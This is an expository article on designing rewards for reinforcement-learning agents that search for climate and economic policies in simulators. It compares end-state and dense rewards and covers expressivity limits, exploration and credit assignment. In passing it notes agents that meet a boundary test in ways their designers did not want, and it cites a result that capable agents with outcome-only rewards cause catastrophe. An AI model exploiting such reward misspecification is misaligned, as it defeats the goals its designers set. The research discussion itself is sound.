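# Reward design for reinforcement learning in long-horizon policy problems: end-state rewards and dense economic or environmental signals

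## Rewards, time horizons and policy simulators

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, in response. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The method became known for playing games such as chess and Go, and some researchers now use it to search for public policies. They let an agent control a simulated economy, climate or epidemic and try out measures, such as a carbon tax path, whose effects take decades to appear. The researchers must first decide what earns a reward. It could be a single score for the state of the simulated world at the end, or a running score of output, emissions or welfare.

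### A government that sets a carbon price

*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world government that sets one carbon price, a charge on every tonne of carbon dioxide, and revises it every five years from 2025 to 2060. It builds on GCAM, a large simulator that links energy, water, land, climate and the economy.

The state is the full condition of the simulated world at a given moment. The agent observes only 22 numbers that summarize it, including the year, the temperature, the emissions of five world regions and the shares of coal, gas, wind and other sources in electricity. Its action is to set the price, a whole number from 0 to 1,000 per tonne. The simulator then runs forward five years and returns new observations and a reward. An episode is one run from start to end, which here takes seven rounds and finishes in 2060. The horizon is either the number of decisions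 in an episode, here seven, or the time they cover, here 35 years.

Training produces a rule that picks an action in each situation. For example, the rule might raise the carbon price whenever emissions have grown since the last decision. Researchers call this rule a policy, which can be confusing in this field because a carbon tax is also a policy. Here, "learned policy" means the rule, and "public policy" means the price path it produces.

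In GCAM-Gym, the reward at each step is the negative of a weighted sum of four penalties. The climate penalty is the square of the temperature's excess over 1.5°C. If a period ends at 2.0°C, this penalty is 0.25, or 0.10 after applying its weight of 0.40. The other three penalties, after scaling and weighting, would be 0.03 if carbon tax revenue is 1% of economic output, 0.075 if the electricity price has risen 15% since the last period, and 0.045 if an index of inequality in per-person emissions across the five regions is 0.3. The reward for that period would then be −0.25.

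An agent that looked only at its next reward would never accept a cost now for a benefit later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. For an episode of n steps with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the discounted return from the start is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for it. A factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86. When the end date is fixed in advance, γ can simply be 1, and Zhang and colleagues add up their seven rewards without any discount.

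The discount factor applies per step, regardless of how long a step is. At 0.99, the last of seven rewards given every five years keeps 94% of its weight, while the last of 70 yearly rewards keeps only half. At 0.999, the last yearly reward keeps 93%. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) uses 0.999 for a climate game that runs from 2016 to 2085. This choice also determines how much rewards in the 2080s count.

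### Why put an agent inside a climate-economy model

GCAM is an integrated assessment model, a simulator that couples an economy to the climate. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions warm the planet, and in many of these models the warming then harms the economy. Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) point out in *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* that the United Nations lists 29 such models on its website and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) relies heavily on their results. Some track thousands of variables, while the AYS model, which is popular for experiments with learning agents, tracks three: excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy.

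Governments and their advisers mostly use such models to test ideas they already have, for example by entering a set of pledges and calculating the resulting emissions. Modellers can also search for the best path, usually with a numerical solver that maximises a fixed objective, often a measure of social welfare. The position paper *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) lists the weaknesses of this approach. Solvers may need simplifying assumptions to reach a solution, they tend to explore a small part of the possible solutions, and they often return one "optimal" path with little indication of how it would perform under different conditions.

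A learning agent needs only to run the simulator and see what happens, and it improves its estimates only for the situations it visits. There is some evidence that this helps. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in the AYS model and found paths that stayed within the model's environmental and economic limits. An earlier study that searched a grid of the model's possible states had judged such paths impossible.

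The case for reinforcement-learning agents is weaker where older methods work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compared the two on a range of economic problems and concluded that learning is useful where the exact solution can't be computed. On the other problems, the exact method generally matched or beat it. In GCAM-Gym, too, the best-scoring method among those with equal budgets was an optimiser that proposes all seven prices at once and then refines its better proposals. The reinforcement-learning agent set a carbon price of zero in every period, but it had trained on a simplified stand-in for GCAM, so this result is weak evidence of what an agent could learn from the full model.

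A new search method still needs an objective. Strnad and colleagues note that the results of integrated assessment models already depend heavily on the target function, which the modeler often has to choose. Reward functions in reinforcement learning have the same problem.

### Three properties of a reward

Researchers usually classify rewards as sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, or dense, meaning informative at most or all steps. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines the density of a reward as the share of all possible transitions between states whose reward exceeds the usual base amount. This measure is useful for comparing mazes, but for policy simulators it combines three choices that a designer can make separately.

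One is when the reward arrives, at each step or only at the end. Another is how fine it is: a binary reward has two values, for success and failure, while a graded one distinguishes a near miss from a disaster. The third is what it measures, which may be the thing the designers want or a proxy, some measurable quantity that stands in for it. The carbon-price agent could receive any of these:

| Reward | When it arrives | How fine it is | What it measures |
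|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the temperature in 2060 is at or below 2°C, otherwise 0 | Once, at the end | Binary | Whether the world meets the 2°C goal |
| Minus the number of degrees above 2°C in 2060 | Once, at the end | Graded | How far the world misses the goal |
| 1 for each five-year period that ends at or below 2°C | Each step | Binary | Time spent within the limit |
| The four weighted penalties of Zhang and colleagues | Each step | Graded | Proxies for climate harm, cost, fairness and price stability |

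The third row shows that a binary reward need not be sparse, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Strnad and colleagues used this type of reward, which they call a survival reward. It is 1 at every step inside the model's limits and 0 at every step outside them. Each reward has two possible values, but the return is graded. If the carbon-price agent first crosses 2°C in the period that ends in 2045 and stays above it, its return is 3; if it never crosses, its return is 7. The return therefore records how long the world stayed safe, which a single binary reward in 2060 could not do.

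The timing of rewards matters even when their number stays the same. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained a team of agents to cross a grid blocked by lasers and gave a bonus when an agent first got past each beam. They then delayed the bonus by up to four steps. The agents learned to reach the exit better when the bonus came sooner.

The third property is the most relevant to public policy, but the terms "sparse" and "dense" do not describe it. GCAM-Gym's cost penalty is carbon tax revenue divided by output, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge does not measure lost consumption or welfare. A tax high enough to drive emissions to zero would raise no revenue, so its penalty would also be zero. Their fairness term compares average emissions between regions but does not account for who pays for the measures.

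Such proxies can diverge from the goal. Zhang and colleagues checked separately whether each price path ended at or below 2°C. The agent that never charged for carbon failed, ending at 2.26°C, with a return of −0.850. One rival search method found paths that passed in all ten of its runs, but its best return in a typical run was about −0.900, lower than the return for never charging. The highest-scoring optimiser did better than never charging, with a return of about −0.71, and also passed in every run. These figures are provisional because the software that reported the temperature had faults. In one check, switching off a faulty routine changed a path's final temperature from −0.66°C to 1.96°C.

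### An end-state verdict or a rich signal

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz put reward definition first among the open problems in their 2025 paper. They write that a designer can give a binary reward for reaching a certain end state, which can represent aims as complex as sustainability and equity but "may mask important nuances of the underlying simulation". The designer can instead use rich signals tied directly to an economic or environmental variable, but this introduces some bias towards that variable. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment that would settle which kind of reward is better.

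The carbon-price example shows both halves of the dilemma. If the reward depends only on whether the target is met in 2060, a path that ends at 2.01°C gets the same reward as one that ends at 4°C. Two paths that both succeed also get the same reward, even if one of them ruined a region on the way. The designer could add conditions to the definition of success, such as a minimum income, though theorists have proved limits on what any reward can express. The reward would still have only two possible values. A reward tied to output distinguishes all these cases, but it also makes output the agent's objective.

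However, the two options differ in all three properties at once. The first is late, binary and close to the goal, while the second is a frequent, graded proxy. Comparing them therefore cannot show which difference produced the result. The properties can also be combined in other ways. In the AYS model, *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) had already used a mixed reward of 1 for reaching the desirable end state, −1 for crossing an environmental or economic limit, and 0 otherwise.

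### What long delays do to the choice

A climate measure's effect on temperature may not be detectable until after the episode ends. *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the IPCC by Allan, Arias and colleagues, compares low-emissions and high-emissions futures. The difference shows in the concentration of carbon dioxide after five to ten years, but in global temperature only after 20 to 30, because natural swings in the climate hide it at first. For a price set in 2025, the effect on temperature would become detectable between 2045 and 2055, four to six decisions later. On the longer estimate, only the first two of the seven prices would have a detectable effect on temperature before the episode ends. A simulator without natural swings would show the effect sooner, but it would still be small in the early years.

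Giving a reward at every step does not solve this problem. The temperature in 2030 mostly reflects emissions from before the agent's first decision, so the agent learns very little from the climate part of the first reward about the price it has just set. The cost part responds immediately. Rudd-Jones and colleagues make a similar point about strict legislation, where even with a dense reward an agent may receive poor rewards for a long time before it receives good ones. This makes exploration, or trying actions with unknown results, difficult. Discounting reduces the late benefit further. A reward given only in 2060 avoids this bias towards cheap early choices, but it does not show the agent which of its seven decisions mattered.

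The end date causes problems for both kinds of reward. A high carbon price in 2055 does most of its good after 2060, when rewards are no longer counted. A dense reward would include the policy's cost but miss most of its benefit, and an end-state reward would barely change. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues deal with this by adding a 15-year projection of climate damage to the final reward. Their agents therefore receive a reward for every simulated year and another for the state they leave at the end.

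Agents can learn to act on effects this remote, but they learn slowly. Strnad and colleagues trained an agent in the larger of their two models, where an episode could last 500 years. The agent settled into doing nothing between years 20 and 60, which kept the world within its limits for a while but broke the carbon limit some time after year 100. It took many more episodes for the agent to learn early measures whose benefit came much later. With still more training, its success rate fell again. The researchers suspect that experience from the calm later years had filled the agent's memory and crowded out the early years, when the important decisions were made.

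## What a single end-state reward can and cannot express

A binary end-state reward reduces everything designers want from decades of public policy to one number, given once. Many researchers believe that a single reward signal can express any goal. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stated this belief as the reward hypothesis: whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. The expected sum is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

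*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that abilities such as perception, planning and language arise in an agent because they help it to maximise reward in a rich environment. People often confuse this claim with Sutton's, but the two are different. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Rudd-Jones and colleagues cite the paper when they suggest that a binary end-state reward can represent complex aims.

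AlphaZero only weakly supports that suggestion, because winning is the whole aim in Go and the rules define it exactly. No rules define a good state of the world in 2060, so the designers have to write the definition themselves. Researchers also disagree about whether one number is enough. Silver and colleagues regard methods that use several rewards, or that build in an attitude to risk, as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct reply, contests this. Mathematicians have since settled part of the argument.

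### Goals that no ordinary reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer who has a task in mind and can convey it to an agent only through a reward. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable learned policies, with all others unacceptable;
- a ranking of learned policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
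- a ranking of paths, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the halfway point in under twenty".

Markov rewards, the standard type, depend on the current state and action but not on what happened before. For each kind of task studied, there is proof that some cases cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

Their smallest interesting example has two states with two actions in each, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. In an equivalent carbon-pricing problem, a government sets a high or low price in each of two periods and wants a high price in exactly one of them, no matter which. If the state in the second period does not record the first price, the designer can choose only four rewards: a for a high price and b for a low price in the first period, and c for high and d for low in the second.

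| Prices | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| High, then low | Yes | a + d |
| Low, then high | Yes | b + c |
| High, then high | No | a + c |
| Low, then low | No | b + d |

The two acceptable returns add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable paths scored higher than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales c and d. The reward scores each period separately, but whether a high price is good or bad depends on the other period. An end-state reward could express this goal, but only if the final state recorded the number of high-price periods.

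Tasks that no reward can express are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable learned policies at a time, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable learned policies became less alike. The researchers found an efficient algorithm that constructs a matching reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. A task can have a matching reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This complicates reward design for climate policy, where modellers disagree about how strongly temperature responds to carbon.

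### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what a designer's preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They found five conditions. The first four come from the classical theory of utility by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two prospects, even if the verdict is indifference.
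- **Transitivity:** a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor from 0 to 1.

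The first four conditions guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history. The reward for each event is the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. The fifth condition makes a Markov reward possible. The carbon-price task violates this condition because the better second price is low after a high first price and high after a low one. A discount factor can weaken a preference but can't produce this reversal.

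A binary end-state reward satisfies the first four conditions by assigning a utility of 1 to histories that pass and 0 to the rest. It expresses a coherent preference, though perhaps not one that anybody holds. Designers cannot make it express a stronger commitment by increasing the reward for success. As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the size of a reward has meaning only through the ranking of learned policies that it produces. In an episode of fixed length, a reward of 1,000 for success produces the same ranking as a reward of 1.

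Many public goals violate independence. Suppose a government wants the highest average output among plans whose average warming is at most 2°C. Plan A gives 2.1°C and an output of 110, and plan B gives 1.9°C and 100, so the government chooses B. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the chosen plan goes ahead or is replaced by plan C, which gives 1.5°C and 90. Choosing A now gives averages of 1.8°C and 100, while B gives 1.7°C and 95, so the government switches to A. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can fall outside the hypothesis. Limits on averages are a normal way to state a goal, though a defender of the hypothesis could answer that the government's goal is incoherent. A designer who wants such a limit needs something other than a single reward.

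*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more specific limits for three classes of goal, all of which occur in public policy.

The first class combines several objectives. Suppose designers have separate rewards for climate, output and equality, and rank policies by a rule that combines the three expected returns. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is a weighted sum. With rare exceptions, this excludes rules that give climate strict priority, maximise the lowest return, count how many returns reach a target, or maximise output once the climate return reaches a threshold.

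Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences, but Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can produce a risk-averse version of the original return across all conceivable paths. A single final reward has an advantage here because, in an episode of fixed length, the return is that reward times a constant discount, so designers can apply any function to it.

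Skalse and Abate call the remaining class of goals modal, because they concern what is possible. An example is "the world must always be able to get back below 2°C", whether or not it actually does. An ordinary reward can express this goal in one known environment, but no single reward can express a modal goal in every environment unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. Designers with a simulator could in theory list every state from which a return below 2°C is possible, but this would be laborious and the list would hold only for that simulator.

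These proofs use a strict standard that requires the reward to rank all learned policies correctly. A weaker standard requires it only to rank the right one first. Skalse and Abate note that, under the weaker standard, a suitable Markov reward exists for any fixed rule that picks one action in each state. They prefer the strict standard because agents in complex environments rarely find the best learned policy, so the ranking of the others matters. Also, a designer who already knew the best rule would not need to search for it.

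### Thresholds as hidden weights

A designer might define success as carbon below X, output above Y and inequality below Z. All three are properties of the final state, so this is a valid end-state reward. It also seems to spare the designer from deciding how much output a given amount of carbon is worth.

The thresholds still determine how the reward trades one goal against another. Suppose the reward is 1 only if carbon dioxide in the air is at most 480 parts per million, output is at least 150 (where 2025 is 100) and an inequality index is at most 0.40. A path that ends at 479, 151 and 0.39 scores 1. A path that ends at 481, 200 and 0.25 scores 0, although its output is about a third higher and its inequality much lower. A difference of two parts per million across the limit therefore outweighs any gain in the other two goals, while a reduction from 479 to 440 adds nothing to the reward.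 Raising the carbon dioxide limit from 480 to 482 would let both paths pass.

When outcomes are uncertain, designers can calculate the implied weights. If the chances of meeting the carbon, output and inequality limits are 50%, 90% and 90%, and they are independent, the chance of passing is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 40.5%. Raising the chance of meeting the carbon limit by one percentage point then improves the chance of passing as much as raising the chance for output by 1.8 points. If the designers loosen the carbon limit until the chance of meeting it is also 90%, a one-point increase in either has the same effect. A stricter limit therefore gives its goal more implicit weight.

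Thresholds do suit some goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that an animal's bodily needs have lethal limits, so they work more like minimum requirements than quantities to maximise. A reward of 1 for staying within the limits represents them exactly, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that no single reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal. But the reward leaves out the idea of "enough". An agent trained on the test would give up all output above 150 to raise the chance of staying within the limits from 99% to 99.1%, even where a person would be satisfied with 99%.

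### Three paths that all pass

The following invented paths start in 2025 at 425 parts per million and face the same three limits in 2060.

| Path | Highest carbon | Carbon in 2060 | Output in 2060 | Inequality in 2060 | First meets all limits | Score in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | 450 | 448 | 165 | 0.35 | 2055 | 1 |
| Late recession | 479 | 479 | 152 | 0.39 | 2045 | 1 |
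| Overshoot and return | 490 | 479 | 180 | 0.38 | 2040 | 1 |

On the early-action path, a high carbon price from the start slows growth but keeps carbon far below the limit. On the late-recession path, the government does little until output reaches 190 in 2050, then forces a recession that cuts output by a fifth and halts the rise in carbon just in time. On the third path, the economy grows quickly, carbon exceeds the limit and peaks in 2045, and the world then removes enough of it from the air to pass the end-state test in 2060. Many published climate scenarios with a 2100 target follow this pattern.

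A tie is the correct result if the designers consider all three paths equally good. Otherwise, the choice among them will depend on something other than the designers' goals.

Discounting can't break the tie if the test takes place only in 2060, because it reduces all three rewards equally. But designers often end an episode as soon as the agent reaches its goal. With decisions every five years and a discount factor of 0.99, the overshoot path would then earn a discounted reward of 0.980 in 2040, the recession path 0.970 in 2045 and early action 0.951 in 2055. The agent would prefer the overshoot path and receive its reward before the overshoot began.

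Otherwise the outcome depends on chance and on the learning algorithm. An agent starts by trying actions more or less at random, so it is likely to settle on the first passing path it finds, and paths that many different sequences of actions can produce are easier to find. Once almost every run scores 1, the returns hardly differ and provide little signal for changing the agent's behaviour. Some algorithms also give a small bonus for varied actions, which favours paths that still pass when the actions vary.

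A reward that depends only on the outcome, and not on how it came about, can leave several options tied for best, so a definition of the ideal agent needs a rule for choosing among them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) numbers all the possible probability distributions over outcomes in an arbitrary order and has the agent choose the lowest-numbered of the best.

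The paper's main result is that, under its conditions, a very capable agent causes a catastrophe with almost any fixed reward of this type unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. Three thresholds stored as 32-bit numbers can supply at most 96 bits. However, an "outcome" in the paper's model can be a whole history, so the result also applies to many dense rewards. The danger comes partly from a vast choice of strategies, and an agent that can only set a carbon price in a simulator has few. Even so, agents in a small climate-economy model have met a boundary test in ways their designers did not want.

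### Near misses and catastrophes

The expected value of a reward that is either 1 or 0 is the probability of getting 1. An agent trained on a binary test therefore maximises its chance of passing, and how badly it fails does not affect its reward.

Suppose plan A passes in 80% of runs and otherwise ends at 482 parts per million. Plan B passes in 82% of runs and otherwise ends at 600 parts per million, with output cut in half. The agent prefers B because its expected reward is 0.82, compared with 0.80 for A.

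The effect is strongest when the agent is about to fail. Suppose that by 2055 every ordinary measure leads to 482 parts per million, two above the limit. The agent could also take a gamble with a 5% chance of ending at 479 and a 95% chance of ending at 600. The ordinary measures have an expected reward of 0 and the gamble has an expected reward of 0.05, so the agent gambles. When it is comfortably within the limits, by contrast, it will give up almost any amount of surplus output for a little more certainty. The designers never chose this attitude to risk, which depends on where the agent stands relative to the thresholds. A stricter limit would add a safety margin, but the agent would behave the same way around the new limit.

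### What the repairs cost

Designers can make an overshoot count by adding the path's history to the state. If the state includes the highest carbon level so far, the final test can require that carbon never exceeded 480. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, automated this step. The designer uses a formal language to write a rule about the whole sequence of events, for example that a robot must get permission before it enters a restricted area. An algorithm then finds the smallest addition to the state needed to track the rule.

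Adding facts about the past makes the state larger and the problem harder to solve. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten facts can multiply it by 1,024. In the worst case, Brafman and colleagues' addition to the state grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule, though they report that it usually stays manageable. The designers must also know in advance which parts of the past matter. A record of peak carbon would reveal the overshoot but not the recession. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes agents that learn what to remember by comparing runs that earned a reward with runs that didn't.

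Sometimes an agent needs only a running total of its past rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds this total, adjusted for discounting, to the state and calls it the "stock". The stock is useful because whether a gamble is worth taking often depends on what the agent has already earned. With it, an agent can limit its worst outcomes or keep its return near a target. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores on request. Designers can also replace the sum of rewards with another running summary, such as the worst reward so far. In the experiments in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025), this choice strongly affected which behaviour the agent preferred. The method does not directly cover quantities such as the median, which an agent can't update from a short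 summary.

Formal languages for rules about sequences also can't express some goals. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of stating a goal. It finds that linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what "always" or "eventually" happens, can express some rankings that Markov rewards can't, and vice versa.

A graded final score distinguishes near misses from large ones. Suppose the agent loses one point for each part per million above 480. Plan A then averages −0.4 and plan B −21.6, so the agent chooses A. In 2055 it chooses the near miss, which scores −2, over the gamble, which averages −114. But once the score also covers output and inequality, the designers must decide how many points to deduct for each shortfall, which brings back the weights that the thresholds had hidden. The three passing paths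 still tie, now at 0. Extra credit for doing better than the limits would break the tie, but it could also let high output compensate for too much carbon.

The remaining option is to impose constraints along the way. If the carbon limit applies in every period, the overshoot path fails. Strnad and colleagues' survival reward works on this principle. But with three limits in seven periods, the designers must set 21 thresholds instead of three. They can't repeat the final values, because every path would fail a minimum output of 150 in 2030. They need a schedule of rising minimums, and writing one already settles much of the public policy that the agent was supposed to find. Strict limits would also reject a path that exceeded 480 by one part per million for a few years and did better in every other way.

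Designers can avoid this strictness by limiting only the average over many runs. Abel and Ho list constrained goals among those that can express more than a Markov reward and can still be solved efficiently step by step. Skalse and Abate point to learning algorithms built for such goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards, kept separate, can pick out any chosen set of acceptable learned policies, provided the policies are deterministic. However, a limit on the average does little to constrain any single run. If half the runs end at 440 and half at 520, they meet an average limit of 480, but the real world gets only one run, which could end at 520.

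## Why learning from a reward at the end is hard

An end-state reward can express a goal correctly and still be very hard to learn from. The agent has to succeed at least once before it can learn what leads to success. Each episode gives it very little information, and the reward doesn't show which of its decisions mattered. These are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Finding a first success

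Suppose a government sets either a high or a low carbon price every year for 35 years, and exactly one sequence of choices earns the reward. There are 2³⁵ sequences, so an agent that chooses at random needs about 34 billion episodes on average to find the right one. If each simulated episode takes a minute, the search takes about 65,000 years. With one choice every five years, there are only 2⁷ sequences, and the average falls to 128 episodes, or about two hours.

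*Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a reward at random falls exponentially as the horizon grows. Its method works somewhat like the five-year schedule. One part of the agent makes a decision every few steps and another part carries it out, so there are fewer high-level decisions to get right.

Success is usually easier to find in real simulators than in this example because many paths succeed. Warming depends mainly on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so different price paths can end at nearly the same temperature. The number of episodes random search needs depends on the share of paths that succeed. If a high price in at least 20 of the 35 years is enough, in any order, a random path has a 25% chance of success and the agent needs four episodes on average. If it takes 30 high-price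 years, the chance drops to about 1 in 89,000. Extra conditions also reduce the share quickly. If 1% of random paths meet each of three independent limits, only one path in a million meets all three.

### How much information a pass or fail carries

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If an episode succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

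H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the training of language models, explains that the maximum is one bit per episode, at a success rate of 50%. At 1% the average is about 0.08 bits. A success would carry 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in 100 episodes, and each failure carries about 0.014. The average is the same at 99%, so an agent that already succeeds almost every time also learns slowly. A batch of episodes that all fail gives the agent nothing to compare, which is a familiar problem in training language models too.

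In the example with one successful path, the agent needs 35 bits to identify that path, one for each yearly choice, but a random episode provides about a billionth of a bit.

A graded reward can carry more information than a verdict of success or failure. Oxford AIGI notes that a 32-bit number can carry up to 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. These figures are upper limits and don't reflect what the information is about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that the few bits in a verdict on success all concern the goal, while most of the bits in a richer signal concern other things. For example, a yearly output figure carries a lot of information about output but perhaps very little about whether the economy is sustainable. The same essay accepts that the shortage of information is severe for an agent that learns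 everything from scratch, as agents in policy simulators usually do.

### Discounting and credit assignment

At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its full value, but at 0.97 it counts for only 0.05. A measure that reduces reward by 0.1 now and adds 1 after 100 steps is therefore worth taking at 0.99 but not at 0.97.

Discounting a single reward at a fixed end date also shrinks the differences the agent has to detect. Suppose the right first action raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.97 and a reward of 1 that comes 100 steps later, this changes the expected return by only 0.005. Many agents estimate such returns with a neural network, whose errors can easily hide a difference of this size.

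A discount factor closer to 1 isn't always better for learning. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) compared ten discount factors between 0.5 and 1 on a task where agents collected 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. A factor of 0.938 gave the highest total when the clusters were compact, and 0.969 did when the rewards were more scattered. An agent with factor γ looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so the best planning distance doubled from about 16 steps to 32. Higher factors also did better when there were fewer rewards. A factor of 1 was not the best in these tests, even though the researchers judged the agents by their undiscounted total. The discount factor that makes learning easiest may therefore differ from the one that reflects how much the future should count.

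Once the agent has seen some successes, it must work out what caused them. A simple learning algorithm makes every action in a successful episode more likely, including those that did nothing or did harm, and relies on these errors to cancel out over many episodes. Suppose a high price in the first year raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. The agent needs about 400 episodes, half of them with the high price, before this difference is twice its standard error. If the high price raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the agent needs about 40,000.

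In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested how learning changes when feedback comes later. Small neural networks had to copy or reverse strings of two symbols, sometimes with every symbol flipped. With a reward for each correct symbol, the widely used algorithm PPO reached an error of 1% on three of four such tasks with ten symbols. When credit stopped at the first mistake, PPO reached that error on none of the four. In the hardest test, a network had to reverse a string and earned a reward only if the whole answer was right. PPO then got 39% of strings wrong at a length of seven and over 95% at a length of ten. A random answer of ten symbols is right once in 1,024 attempts, so a network could still succeed by chance. Kaddour's own algorithm, with the same number of attempts, got 2% wrong at length seven and 19% at length ten. How hard it is to learn from an end-state reward therefore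 depends partly on the learning algorithm.

When success is easy to reach, relying on a reward at the end may slow learning without hurting final performance. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned to rotate a crystal into a target position. Both versions of its reward gave 100 points for success. One also scored the direction and size of each turn, while the other subtracted one point for every step, whatever the turn. The agent learned more slowly without the detailed scores but performed equally well by the end of training.

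### Deep sea: when the way to the prize costs something

A frequent reward can make exploration harder if it encourages moves away from the goal. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) studies this in a test problem called deep sea. A diver starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. Each step takes the diver down one row and either left or right, so an episode lasts N steps. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the diver can reach it only by going right every time. Each step to the right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The chest gives a reward of 1 if it holds treasure and −1 if it holds a bomb, and the diver doesn't know which it holds. If it holds treasure, the best path gives a total reward of 0.99.

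A climate version could have seven decisions, a small penalty for each high carbon price, and a reward of 1 for a stable climate, which requires all seven prices to be high. The total reward is 0 with no high prices, −0.004 with three, −0.009 with six, and 0.99 with all seven. Until the agent tries all seven, the rewards it receives favor setting lower prices.

Osband and colleagues worked out how long agents with different ways of exploring would need. For a grid with 50 rows, their formulas give roughly these figures:

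| How the agent explores | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action that looks best | Probably never learns |
| Usually takes the best-looking action but sometimes a random one | Over a quadrillion |
| Tries an action only for its immediate reward or information | Probably never learns |
| Assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out | At most 50 |
| Picks one plausible estimate at random and follows it for a whole episode | About 100 |

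The penalties in deep sea make the best path harder to find without changing which path is best. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found a strong effect of this kind. Their agents had to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, and a step off the path sent them back to the start. With a reward only for reaching the goal, the five types of agent with a memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best behaviour stayed the same, but every agent's success rate fell to 0%. The agents learned to stay on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out.

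Tests of other versions of the reward showed that more frequent rewards do not help on their own. For the agents with a memory, a small reward for returning to familiar squares reduced the success rate to between 2% and 7%. A reward for progress along the path raised it to between 26% and 75%.

A similar penalty did not cause a collapse in another maze, where the agents had nowhere to wait without being penalized. Many policy simulators do let agents wait, because doing nothing brings little penalty in the early years. Rudd-Jones and colleagues compare strict climate legislation to deep sea for this reason. The agent in GCAM-Gym that set a carbon price of zero in every period may have collapsed in the same way, though the simplified simulator it trained on could also explain the result.

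### When a long horizon matters

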